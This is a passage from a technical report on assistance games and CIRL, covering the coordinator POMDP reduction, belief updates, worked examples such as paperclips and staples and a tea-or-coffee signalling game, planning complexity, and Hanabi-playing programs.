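- The coordinator's action is a pair $(\delta, a^R)$, where $\delta$ is a decision rule from $\Theta$ to $A^H$ and $a^R$ is a single robot action.
- The world moves to $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, \delta(\theta), a^R)$, and $\theta$ stays the same.
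- The observation consists of the human's action $a^H = \delta(\theta)$ and the next world state $s'$.
- The reward is $R(s, \delta(\theta), a^R; \theta)$.

The coordinator gives the robot an action instead of a rule because the robot has no private information for a rule to depend on. In a kitchen example from Malik and colleagues, the human takes bread if the goal is a sandwich and tomatoes if it is soup, while the robot takes bread in either case.

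Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability of $\theta$ given the common information and the past rules. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of $\theta$ is proportional to

$$T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\;\mathbf{1}\{\delta(\theta) = a^H\}\;b(\theta).$$

Once both actions are known, the next world state no longer depends on $\theta$. The factor $T$ is therefore the same for every $\theta$ and cancels, which leaves

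$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\delta(\theta) = a^H\}\; b(\theta)}{\sum_{\vartheta \in \Theta} \mathbf{1}\{\delta(\vartheta) = a^H\}\; b(\vartheta)}.$$

The new probability of $\theta$ is proportional to the old one if the rule assigns the action the human took to $\theta$, and zero otherwise. Suppose there are four recipes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rule is to take bread for the first two and tomatoes for the others. If the human takes bread, the coordinator rules out the last two recipes, and the first two have probabilities $0.4/0.7$ and $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.57 and 0.43.

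The recipes that remain keep their relative odds, so every belief that can arise is the initial belief restricted to some subset of $\Theta$. The number of human actions limits how fast the subset can shrink. A human in the kitchen has four actions (three ingredients or nothing), so two steps can distinguish at most 16 recipes. With twenty recipes, some would need a third step.

The best value the team can reach from world state $s$ and belief $b$ satisfies

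$$V(s,b) = \max_{\delta,\,a^R} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\Big[R(s,\delta(\theta),a^R;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,\delta(\theta),a^R)\,V(s', b')\Big],$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the human takes the action $\delta(\theta)$. The rule therefore affects the value in two ways. It determines what the human contributes to the task now, and it determines what the robot will know at the next step.

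### What the theorem establishes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for every pair of policies in a CIRL game, the coordinator has a policy in this POMDP with the same expected discounted reward. As for teams in general, the proof converts the pair of policies into a policy for the coordinator and back. To convert back, the human and the robot each work out the coordinator's current choice, which consists of a rule for the human and an action for the robot. The human then applies the rule to $\theta$, and the robot takes its action.

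Another NIPS reviewer called this proof "either wrong or not clear enough". The reviewer argued that the robot can't simulate the coordinator because the coordinator's actions include a decision rule for the human. The proof is brief, but the objection fails. To simulate the coordinator, the robot only has to know which function the human is applying, and it can work this out from the common information. It doesn't have to apply the function, which would require knowing $\theta$.

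Corollary 1 describes the form of an optimal pair of policies. Since both members see the world state, the robot's belief about $\theta$ determines the coordinator's whole belief, and a POMDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the belief. With $\Delta(\Theta)$ for the set of probability distributions over $\Theta$, there are therefore optimal policies

$$\pi^H : S \times \Delta(\Theta) \times \Theta \to A^H, \qquad \pi^R : S \times \Delta(\Theta) \to A^R.$$

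*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states the result in its usual short form, that the robot's belief over goals is a sufficient statistic for optimal decisions. So if two histories lead to the same world state and belief, the team can continue in the same way after both without doing any worse.

The corollary covers a pair of policies that the coordinator has chosen together, so the belief may not be sufficient against a human who follows some other policy. Suppose the human always takes whatever ingredient the robot took two steps ago. To predict the human's next action, the robot has to remember its own action from two steps ago, which its belief about the recipe doesn't contain. The corollary also leaves open whether a real human can be made to follow the chosen policy. Finally, the robot has to compute its belief from the rules in the plan, and the corollary guarantees nothing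 if it assumes other rules.

The human also has to take the robot's belief into account. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy depends only on the world state and $\theta$. That claim leaves out the robot's belief, which Corollary 1 includes, and a small example shows that the omission matters. A human wants one of four things, all equally likely, and can press a left or a right button at each step. The robot names one of the four at each step and scores 1 if it is correct. The world state never changes.

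In the best plan, the first press separates the first two things from the last two, and the second press separates the two that remain. A human who wants the second thing presses left and then right, even though the world state and $\theta$ stay the same and only the robot's belief changes between presses. From the third step on, the robot is always right. If the world state and $\theta$ alone determined the human's press, the human would press the same button every time, and the robot could not tell all four things apart. Choosing the button at random, with different odds for each thing, would help, but the robot would learn the answer only gradually.

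### Why the hidden state does not grow

In a general Dec-POMDP, the agents keep receiving private observations, and the coordinator's hidden state must include all the observations they remember. This is why the occupancy state in the two-agent tiger problem grows fast, even though the tiger has only two possible positions.

In a CIRL game, both members see everything that happens after chance has drawn $\theta$. New events therefore add to the common information, which the coordinator condenses into its belief, but not to the hidden state. With two possible recipes, the belief is a single number at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that CIRL is exponentially easier than the general problem, although the number of rules to choose from still grows exponentially with $|\Theta|$.

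The saving shrinks as the amount of private information grows. If the robot had a camera whose pictures the human couldn't see, the coordinator would need a rule for the robot as well, and the hidden state would have to include every picture the robot remembered.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through a game with one human decision and one robot decision. The human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees what the human made and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

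The robot's decision is simpler than the human's. It will learn nothing more about $\theta$, so it should maximize the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by its belief. If $m$ is the mean of $\theta$ under that belief, the expected value is $90(1-m)$ for 90 staples, $90m$ for 90 paperclips, and 50 for 50 of each. The robot should therefore make 50 of each if $m$ is between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise 90 of the item with the higher expected value.

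A human acting alone would compare $2(1-\theta)$ for two staples, 1 for one of each and $2\theta$ for two paperclips. They would make two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above, so one of each is a best choice only at 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples believes that $\theta$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

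Now let the human take the robot's reaction into account. The human is in effect choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips. Staples and the mixture are equally good when

$$92(1-\theta) = 51, \qquad \text{so} \quad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446.$$

By symmetry, making only paperclips is better than making one of each when $\theta$ is above $51/92$, or about 0.554. When $\theta$ is between the two thresholds, the human should make one of each.

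At $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each. The robot responds by making 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, so the team gains a net 4.08.

The robot has no reason to change its replies when the human adopts the new rule. If the human chooses one of each, the robot can now infer that $\theta$ is between 0.446 and 0.554, but the mean is still 0.5, so 50 of each is still best. A robot that wrongly expected the human to act as if alone would falsely believe that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, but would still take the right action.

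The coordinator must choose the width of the middle range. The following totals are for three possible rules, averaged over all values of $\theta$, with the robot responding optimally to each.

| The human makes one of each if $\theta$ is | Average value of everything made |
|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 69.00 |
| between 41/92 and 51/92 | 69.27 |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | 68.11 |

The rule in the second row is best. If the range is too wide, the robot makes 50 of each in many cases where 90 of one item would be worth more. A robot that knew $\theta$ from the start would raise the average only to 69.28, because the human could then always make the two items worth most. The robot therefore learns almost everything it could use from the human's single action.

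Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the game to prove that demonstrating a task as an expert would perform it alone is not always the best response to a robot that expects such a demonstration. One reviewer at NIPS asked whether this was only because the human and the robot have different abilities. In this game, that is the only reason. If the robot could make 100 of one item instead of 90, the human would compare $102(1-\theta)$, 51 and $102\theta$, and both thresholds would move to 0.5.

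The paper's experiment shows that the result can also hold when the human and robot have the same abilities. A human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and the robot then steers itself with the same moves. Some areas of the grid give more reward than others, and the robot uses IRL to infer which. An expert drives straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that spot is. A human who wants to teach also visits other areas with high rewards.

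The measure of success was regret, the reward the robot misses because it doesn't know the true reward function. Across 500 random reward functions with three features each, expert demonstrations led to a regret of 11.3 and instructive ones to 0.2. With ten features, the figures were 16.1 and 4.3. A reviewer wondered whether the difference arose because the human could demonstrate only one path. That probably explains some of it, since an expert who started from several places would reveal more of the grid.

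### A human who is part of the environment

A simpler model treats the human as a fixed part of the environment, like the cook who acts by habit, so the robot faces an ordinary POMDP. If the human takes action $a^H$ with a known probability $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, the robot's new belief in $\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\,b(\theta)$. Laidlaw and colleagues use this model to train an assistant that helps build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In tests with a simulated human trained by imitation, the assistant reduced the number of blocks the human placed or broke from about 200 to 158. But a human with a fixed policy doesn't respond to the robot's beliefs, so the model leaves out the human's reason to teach, which makes one of each the right choice at $\theta = 0.49$.

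### Conveying a target through the system itself

Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, study a control problem with the same information structure. A leader and a follower together steer a linear system towards a target state $x_*$, which only the leader knows. They can't send each other messages, but both see the system's state $x_t$ exactly. The state changes by

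$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B_1 v_t + B_2 q_t + w_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the leader's input, $q_t$ is the follower's and $w_t$ is normally distributed noise. The team pays for its distance from the target and for the size of its inputs.

The target corresponds to $\theta$. The follower sees only the noisy effect of the leader's action on the state, whereas the robot in a CIRL game sees the human's action itself. The leader still has no useful private information beyond the target, because its past inputs follow from the target, the past states and the rules.

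If both knew the target, the best inputs would combine a correction for the current state with a push towards the target. The follower can't calculate the push, so both members base it on the follower's current estimate $\hat{x}_t$ of the target, and the leader adds a signal $s_t$:

$$v_t = -K^l_t x_t + D^l_t \hat{x}_t + s_t, \qquad q_t = -K^f_t x_t + D^f_t \hat{x}_t.$$

The matrices $K$ and $D$ come from the ordinary problem in which both the leader and the follower know the target. The signal is a linear function of the follower's error, $x_* - \hat{x}_t$. When the next state arrives, the follower subtracts the part it could predict, which leaves $B_1 s_t + w_t$, and uses this remainder to improve its estimate. The leader sees the same states and can compute the same estimate, so it knows the remaining error and signals it at the next step.

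These policies have the form given in Corollary 1. The follower's action depends on the state and its belief about the target, and the leader's action depends on both of these and the target itself. The belief is a normal distribution whose spread both agents can calculate in advance. Because of the noise, the follower never rules out any target and only judges some more likely and others less.

In one dimension with $B_1 = 1$, each step divides the variance of the follower's error by 1 plus the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. If the signal and noise variances are equal, the error variance halves at every step, and after ten steps it is about a thousandth of its initial value. Chen and Gündüz prove that, in general, the error shrinks towards zero if the leader can push the state in every direction and the signal never becomes too weak. A leader who can push in only some directions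 has to signal different parts of the target in turn.

A stronger signal informs the follower sooner but disturbs the system more. In simulations with a four-dimensional state, the version with the best signal strength had a lower cost than one that reduced the follower's error faster. Its cost was close to that of a team whose follower knows the target from the start, which is a lower bound for any scheme. When the leader steered alone, the cost was typically more than twice this bound. Chen and Gündüz do not prove that their scheme is optimal. They make the leader push towards the follower's estimate instead of the true target to simplify the analysis, and they leave open which is better. But the simulations suggest that a better scheme could lower the cost only slightly in the cases they tried.

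In Witsenhausen's two-person problem from 1968, the team also benefits from signalling through the system, but it is unclear what the first member should convey, whereas here the message is clear and never changes. The scheme relies on both members seeing the same state. If each had their own noisy observations of it, the leader could not compute the follower's estimate and so wouldn't know which error to correct.

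## What the coordinator's problem costs to solve

The drawback of a single coordinator is that the number of decision rules it must choose from grows exponentially with the members' private information. In an assistance game, a planner can find the best rule for the human without listing all of them, because the choice splits into one small problem for each value of $\theta$. For larger teams, researchers mostly rely on sampling and learning, which give up some or all of the guarantee of an optimal plan.

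### How many rules there are

A member with $u$ actions and $m$ possible pieces of private information has $u^m$ decision rules, and the number of combinations for the whole team is the product of the members' numbers. The table shows three cases from Garrido-Merchán, starting with the two rescuers.

| Members | Private observations each | Actions each | Rules per member | Joint rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
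| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 65,536 | about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ |

Adding a fourth member in the last case would raise the number of joint rules to about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Giving each of the three members 16 possible observations instead of eight would raise it to about $7.9 \times 10^{28}$. These are the choices for one belief at one time step.

A cleverer conversion can't remove this growth in general. If an efficient method could turn every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP only polynomially larger, a computer could solve Dec-POMDPs with polynomial memory. PSPACE, exponential time and NEXP would then be the same class, which few complexity theorists expect. Garrido-Merchán concludes that the coordinator's method is usable when the members have little private information, which in practice means that most of what they observe is public.

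In a CIRL game only the human needs a rule, so the coordinator has $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|$ actions. In the kitchen, where each cook has four actions, that makes 64 with two recipes, 16,384 with six and more than four trillion with twenty.

### A separate choice for each goal

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid listing the human's rules. In a recursion over beliefs, the coordinator has to choose the human's actions for all goals together, because what the robot infers from an action depends on which goals would lead the human to take it.

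The solution is to fix the robot's plan first. A plan consists of an action $a^R$ and a function $v$, where $v(a^H, s')$ is the plan the robot continues with if the human takes $a^H$ and the world moves to $s'$. Because the plan contains the robot's reaction to every human action, anyone who knows the plan can predict those reactions without knowing what the robot believes.

Every plan has an alpha-vector, which lists its expected total reward for each world state $s$ and reward parameter $\theta$. The standard update computes one for every combination of a human rule $\delta$ and a robot plan:

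$$\alpha_{\delta,a^R,v}(s,\theta) = R(s,\delta(\theta),a^R;\theta) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,\delta(\theta),a^R)\,\alpha_{v(\delta(\theta),s')}(s',\theta).$$

The modified update computes one for every robot plan and finds the human's action by maximising:

$$\alpha_{a^R,v}(s,\theta) = \max_{a^H}\Big[R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{v(a^H,s')}(s',\theta)\Big].$$

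(In the original version the reward depends only on the state, so it stands outside the maximum, and the robot's plan branches only on the human's action.)

To see that the modified update loses nothing, write $Q(\theta, a^H)$ for the expression in square brackets. With the world state and the robot's plan fixed, the action $\delta(\theta)$ appears only in the term for $\theta$, so

$$\max_\delta \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q(\theta,\delta(\theta)) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\max_{a^H} Q(\theta,a^H).$$

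The same human rule is therefore best at every belief. For a given robot plan, each entry of its alpha-vector is at least as large as the corresponding entry for any other rule, so the planner can discard the other rules. By backward induction from the last step, the two updates give the same optimal value.

The human's choices for different goals affect each other only through the choice of the robot's plan. The planner picks the robot plan with the highest average value under the current belief. A plan that responds badly to the human's actions under some goals has a lower average, so the chosen plan responds to each action as well as possible given what Bayes' rule implies about the goal.

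Suppose the cooks have two steps, and the robot plans to take meat and then bread whatever the human does. A human who wants soup (one bread, one meat and two tomatoes) succeeds by taking tomatoes twice and fails after any other first action. A human who wants a sandwich (two bread and one meat) can start by taking bread or doing nothing, but fails after starting with meat or tomatoes. The modified update compares four first actions for each recipe and finds that the robot's plan succeeds with both. The standard update would check all 16 rules for the human's first step, two of which succeed with both recipes. The robot doesn't need to learn which meal the human wants in this example. With more recipes, a fixed sequence may not work, and the robot's second action would then have to depend on the human's first.

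The method requires the human to know everything that is hidden from the robot and everything the robot sees. If the robot had a private camera, the human would have to take the same action whatever the camera showed, and the planner could no longer maximise each entry of the vector separately. Sequential central planning for Dec-POMDPs uses a similar separation, but applies it to each agent's histories rather than to single entries of the hidden state.

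### What remains exponential

Malik and colleagues prove that the modified update reduces the time and memory for one step of exact planning by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. The robot's plans still multiply. In the kitchen, the two cooks' actions determine the next world state, so a plan needs one continuation for each human action. If there are $K$ plans for the remaining steps, adding a step in front gives

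$$|A^R|\,K^{|A^H|}$$

plans. With three ingredients there are four one-step plans, 1,024 two-step plans and more than four trillion three-step plans, although the algorithm discards plans that are not best at any belief as it goes along.

A single-round game in which the robot sees the human's action before replying has $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|^{|A^H|}$ pairs of policies. The modified update removes the first factor but leaves the second. An obstacle of this kind is probably unavoidable. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction $1-1/e$ of the best value, even for these games.

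The 2018 paper compares running times in the cooking game with two ingredients. The table lists these times with the number of two-step plans each update would have to consider if it discarded none.

| Recipes | Joint plans | Standard update (seconds) | Robot plans | Modified update (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 531,441 | 4.4 | 81 | 0.07 |
| 3 | about 43 million | 395 | 81 | 0.11 |
| 4 | about 3.5 billion | out of memory | 81 | 0.16 |
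| 5 | about $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ | out of memory | 81 | 0.22 |
| 6 | about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ | out of memory | 81 | 0.31 |

Adding the third recipe multiplies the number of joint plans by 81 and made the standard update take 89 times as long. With the modified update, an extra recipe only makes each vector longer, so the running time grows slowly. The computer had 16 GB of memory. With more memory, the standard update might have handled four recipes, but probably not six.

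Adding ingredients makes the game harder for both methods, because the robot has more actions to choose from and more human actions to prepare for. With three ingredients, the standard update failed to finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Longer games are also harder. Malik and colleagues used two-step games in their study with human participants because they could solve longer ones only approximately. They also built the modified update into a point-based method (PBVI), which updates values only at selected beliefs, and a sampling method (POMCP), which estimates values from simulated play. The point-based version solved games with up to seven ingredients.

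These results date from 2018, and exact solvers have advanced since, mainly for Dec-POMDPs. In 2020, Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet published an exact method for two agents with one-sided information sharing, which assistance games also have because the human knows everything the robot knows. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, still described occupancy-state solvers as largely limited to hundreds of states and fewer than ten actions. In 2024, sequential central planning greatly reduced the computation needed to update each occupancy state. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues still cited the 2018 algorithm, along with AssistanceZero, as an assistance-game solver that performs well in practice.

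### Searching from the current belief

Dynamic programming chooses decision rules for every belief that might arise. A team can avoid much of this work by planning during play, from its current belief. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Zhang, Miehling and Başar, 2019) does this with a version of POMCP that searches over joint decision rules.

The algorithm builds a tree whose branches alternate between a joint rule and what the members then add to the shared memory. It represents the common-information belief by a few hundred samples, each consisting of a state of the system and the contents of all the private memories. Each simulation

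1. draws one of these samples,
2. picks a joint rule $\gamma$,
3. applies it to the sampled memories to get the members' actions,
4. uses a simulator to find the reward, the next state and the new observations,
5. continues down the branch for whatever the members would have shared.

At a point $h$ in the tree, the algorithm picks the rule with the highest value of

$$V(h\gamma) + \rho\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h\gamma)}}.$$

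Here $V(h\gamma)$ is the average result of earlier simulations that used $\gamma$ at $h$. $N(h)$ is the number of visits to $h$, $N(h\gamma)$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried $\gamma$ there, and $\rho$ is a constant. The second term is larger for rules with few trials, so the algorithm retries a rule whose first results were poor by chance.

Each member runs this search separately, but they all use the same random seed, so they build identical trees and choose the same joint rule without communicating. After they see what the others shared, they simulate the last step again and keep only the samples that produce that same shared information. The estimated values converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows, if the search starts from the true belief. The members need a simulator of the system but no explicit table of its probabilities.

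Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on two defenders of a computer network who learn of each other's actions and alerts with a delay. Each has two actions and four possible private memories, which gives 16 rules per defender and 256 joint rules. The average cost fell as they allowed more simulations. But whenever the search reaches a new point in the tree, it creates a branch for every joint rule, which is feasible for 256 rules but infeasible for $2.8 \times 10^{14}$. The algorithm avoids planning for beliefs that never arise, but it doesn't reduce the number of rules at each belief.

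### Learning rules for Hanabi

The card game Hanabi became the standard test for methods that can't list all the rules a coordinator could choose. Two to five players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks in ascending order, one for each colour, and score a point per card, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or spends a token to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. With two players there are about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ possible pairs of hands at the start.

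In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) applied the coordinator's method to the two-player game. Their program, BAD, uses a public belief, which is what game researchers call a common-information belief. BAD simplifies this belief by treating the cards as independent and keeping a separate distribution for each one.

It also simplifies the choice of a rule. A neural network receives the public belief and one possible private observation, and returns a probability for each action. Drawing an action for every possible observation would produce a complete decision rule. The players share a random seed, so each can work out what the partner would have done with any other private observation, and therefore what the partner's real action reveals. The program represents one distribution over actions per private observation, so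 the description grows linearly with the number of observations instead of exponentially.

BAD scored 24.17 points on average and reached 25 in 59% of games. The best hand-written program for two players averaged 23.37. BAD also developed conventions. After a hint about red or yellow cards, the partner played their newest card more than 80% of the time, whatever its colour. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of what the players learned about their cards came from such conventions, and the rest from the literal content of the hints and counting cards.

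The simplifications make BAD less reliable. Sokota and colleagues found that it fails even on a game small enough for a computer to solve by trying every joint policy. Their own program, CAPI, uses the same kind of network to propose many joint rules, but evaluates each one by its expected reward and the estimated value of the beliefs it leads to. One test was a trading game in which two players each hold one of 12 items and may say one of 12 words before proposing a trade. The first speaker alone has $12^{12}$ possible rules, or about nine trillion. CAPI found an optimal joint policy in 30 of 32 runs, while five methods in which the agents learn without a coordinator never did. However, CAPI's more accurate treatment of beliefs makes it too slow for Hanabi.

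Later Hanabi programs combined learning with search during play. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) names the Simplified Action Decoder as BAD's successor, and SPARTA as the search method that then set the record for programs playing with copies of themselves. SPARTA starts from a policy that all players know and tries each possible next action, assuming that everyone returns to that policy afterwards. A single player has only about 20 actions to try, but searching over one move by each of two players would mean comparing about $20^{20}$ joint policies, according to *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021). That paper's method, RL search, instead trains the policy a little further before each move. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists an average two-player score of 24.62 for RL search. That left little room for improvement, since even players who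 can see their own cards average only about 24.9.

More recent programs reach higher scores without planning for the whole public belief. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, argue that such planning wastes computation on every hand a player might hold but doesn't. Their mirror descent search estimates the value $q(a)$ of each action from the player's real situation, multiplies the action's old probability by $e^{\eta q(a)}$, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The step size $\eta$ has to be small because the partners interpret each action by the old policy, and a large change would make their interpretation wrong. In Hanabi, the method matched or beat search based on public beliefs in about a hundredth of the search time. It is guaranteed only to improve the team's policy until no small change helps, so, like the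 person-by-person method, it can stop at a joint policy that is not the best.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) combined this kind of search with a new self-play training method in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their program, Ataraxos, set new records in Hanabi for every number of players from two to five. For two players, it needed about a hundredth of the computation used for the previous record.

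## What the human must know and do

The optimal value of an assistance game depends on what both the human and the robot do. A robot can compute the coordinator's plan and carry out its own half without a mistake, but still do badly if the human doesn't carry out the other half.

1. The theorem matches each of the coordinator's plans with a human policy and a robot policy that together earn the same reward. It guarantees nothing if the human follows some other policy.
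2. The robot learns about $\theta$ by assuming that the human follows the rule in the plan. If the human follows a different rule, the robot draws the wrong conclusions.
3. The plan chooses the rule from the current belief. To know which rule applies, the human must reach the same belief as the robot, from the same prior, shared history and past rules. Both must also break ties in the same way.
4. The human must then take the action that the rule assigns to the true $\theta$.

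### Tea or coffee

A small game, invented for this report, can test each step. A person wants tea with probability $p$ and coffee otherwise. They can't speak, but they can nod or wave. The robot sees the gesture and serves one of the drinks. The team earns 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 if the person waves.

The person has four possible rules, and the robot has four possible ways to respond. The table gives the team's average score for each pair when $p = 0.6$.

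| | Tea after a nod, coffee after a wave | Coffee after a nod, tea after a wave | Always tea | Always coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nod for tea, wave for coffee** | 0.96 | −0.04 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| **Nod for coffee, wave for tea** | −0.06 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| **Always nod** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **Always wave** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In the best pair, the person nods for tea and waves for coffee. The robot always serves the right drink, and the person pays for a wave only 40% of the time. For other values of $p$, the best rule likewise gives the free gesture to the likelier drink, and the optimal value is

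$$1 - 0.1\,\min(p,\,1-p).$$

Without a signal, the robot could only serve the more likely drink and would score $1 - \min(p, 1-p)$. Signalling is therefore worthwhile as long as the penalty for waving is less than 1.

### A value for the pair

Nayyar and colleagues turn a coordinator's plan into a strategy for each team member, and the team's cost matches the coordinator's only if every member uses the strategy made for them. Only one cell in the table has the optimal value of 0.96. If the robot follows its half of the plan (the first column), the team's score can still range from −0.06 to 0.96, depending on the strategy the person uses.

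A person who always nods lowers the score to 0.60. One who nods for coffee and waves for tea lowers it to −0.06, because the robot serves the wrong drink every time. With the same person, a robot that ignored gestures and always served tea would score 0.54, so following the optimal plan can be worse than ignoring the human.

In Mahajan and Mannan's example of two devices sharing a channel, an engineer can program both devices before they start running, but the designer of a household robot programs only the robot.

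Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accordingly distinguish computing an optimal pair of policies from solving the game. They describe the optimal pair as the best the two can do "if they can coordinate perfectly before H observes $\theta$", where H is the human. The timing matters because people might otherwise give the gestures a meaning only once they knew which drink they wanted. Tea drinkers would then want a nod to mean tea and coffee drinkers would want it to mean coffee, so everyone would nod and the robot would learn nothing.

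### What the robot reads into an action

As with the bread in the kitchen, the robot can't interpret a wave without assuming a rule for when the person waves. The wave could mean coffee or tea, or it could carry no information if the person always waves.

If the robot assumes that the person always nods, a wave has probability zero whichever drink they want. If they wave, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and gives no belief. The same thing can happen to programs that play the card game Hanabi. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) points out that when a partner departs even slightly from the agreed policy, the search method SPARTA may find no deal of the cards that fits what it has observed. A learned approximation of the belief, first introduced to speed up the search, becomes critical in such cases.

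The same human actions can also succeed or fail depending on what the robot assumes about the human. In a cooking game from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), the human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that they want salad. In the second turn, the human waits. A pragmatic robot, which assumes that the human chooses actions partly to inform it, reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. It concludes that the human wants soup and helps to finish it. A robot that expects the human to act as if cooking alone doesn't work this out, and the meal fails.

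Sometimes a robot with the wrong assumption leaves the human no way to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example with building blocks, in which a human wants one of two shapes. For shape A, the next block has to go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. A robot that expects the human to build as if alone assumes that someone who wants B is equally likely to start with either block. If its belief in A was $b$ and it sees a block placed at the side, its new belief is

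$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If the robot's initial belief in A is 0.3, seeing the human put a block at the side raises it only to 0.46. B is still more likely, so the robot puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human put a block on top instead, it would only confirm B. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, the human can't prevent the mistake. A robot that expected people who want B to start with the top block would be certain of A as soon as it saw a block at the side.

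A robot that doesn't know which rule the person follows can allow for its uncertainty. Suppose it assigns probability $q$ to the rule of nodding for tea and waving for coffee, and $1-q$ to the reverse. With $p = 0.6$, coffee is the better guess after a wave only if $0.4q > 0.6(1-q)$, that is, when $q$ is above 0.6. After a nod, tea is the better guess if $q$ is above 0.4. When $q$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the robot should serve tea whatever the person does. Its belief is as accurate as it can be, but the score is only about 0.55, less than if the person had never waved.

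### Arriving at the same rule

Suppose the robot correctly believes that $p$ is 0.6 but the person thinks it is 0.4. The person works out the best plan without a mistake, concludes that coffee is more likely and nods for coffee, which gives a score of −0.06.

The size of the person's error about $p$ matters less than whether it puts their estimate on the wrong side of 0.5. If the person thought that $p$ was 0.9, they would still nod for tea and nothing would go wrong. But if $p$ is 0.51 and the person thinks it is 0.49, the score drops from 0.951 to −0.051. A small disagreement about the belief can cause a complete misunderstanding because the best rule changes abruptly at 0.5.

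Both can have the right belief and still do badly. A person who knows that $p$ is 0.6 but thinks the robot believes it is 0.4 will expect the robot to read a nod as coffee. Their best response is then to nod for coffee, and the score is again −0.06. To avoid this, each must know what the other believes, know that the other knows it, and so on. As Foerster and colleagues point out, common knowledge lets players avoid this endless chain. The standard definition of an assistance game provides common knowledge by assuming that both sides know the prior.

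In longer games, the human and the robot must also agree about what has already happened. In the earlier example with two buttons, someone who wants the second of the four things should press left and then right. If they wrongly suspect that the robot missed the first press, they may press left again to start over. The robot counts this as the second press and names the first thing.

Ties between equally good rules are also a problem. At $p = 0.5$, nodding for tea and nodding for coffee are equally good conventions. Either scores 0.95 if both players follow it, but they score −0.05 if they follow different ones. Mahajan and Mannan's solution for two devices sharing a channel has similar ties. When both devices are equally likely to have a packet, it can be optimal for either one to send alone. If the devices resolve the tie differently, either both send and their transmissions collide, or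 both wait and the channel goes unused.

Computer programs can avoid these difficulties by sharing code, random seeds or results. In *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, the joint search uses only public information, so every player could in principle run it independently. For simplicity, the researchers ran it once and gave all the players the result. A person playing with a robot would have to be told the result or work it out.

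### Taking the assigned action

The human must follow the rule as well as know it. At $p = 0.6$, someone who wants coffee must wave, which lowers the payoff by 0.1. If they nod instead because waving feels silly, they get tea.

Occasional slips lower the score only slightly in this game. If the person makes the wrong gesture with probability $\varepsilon$, the average score is $0.96 - 1.02\,\varepsilon$, so a 5% slip rate reduces it to about 0.91. The robot should keep following the gestures as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.4. In other games, slips may change the robot's best policy sooner. Malik and colleagues therefore warn that the robot policy obtained from the coordinator's POMDP is optimal only if the human is guaranteed to pick the optimal action, an assumption they consider unrealistic.

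### Could the human get by with less?

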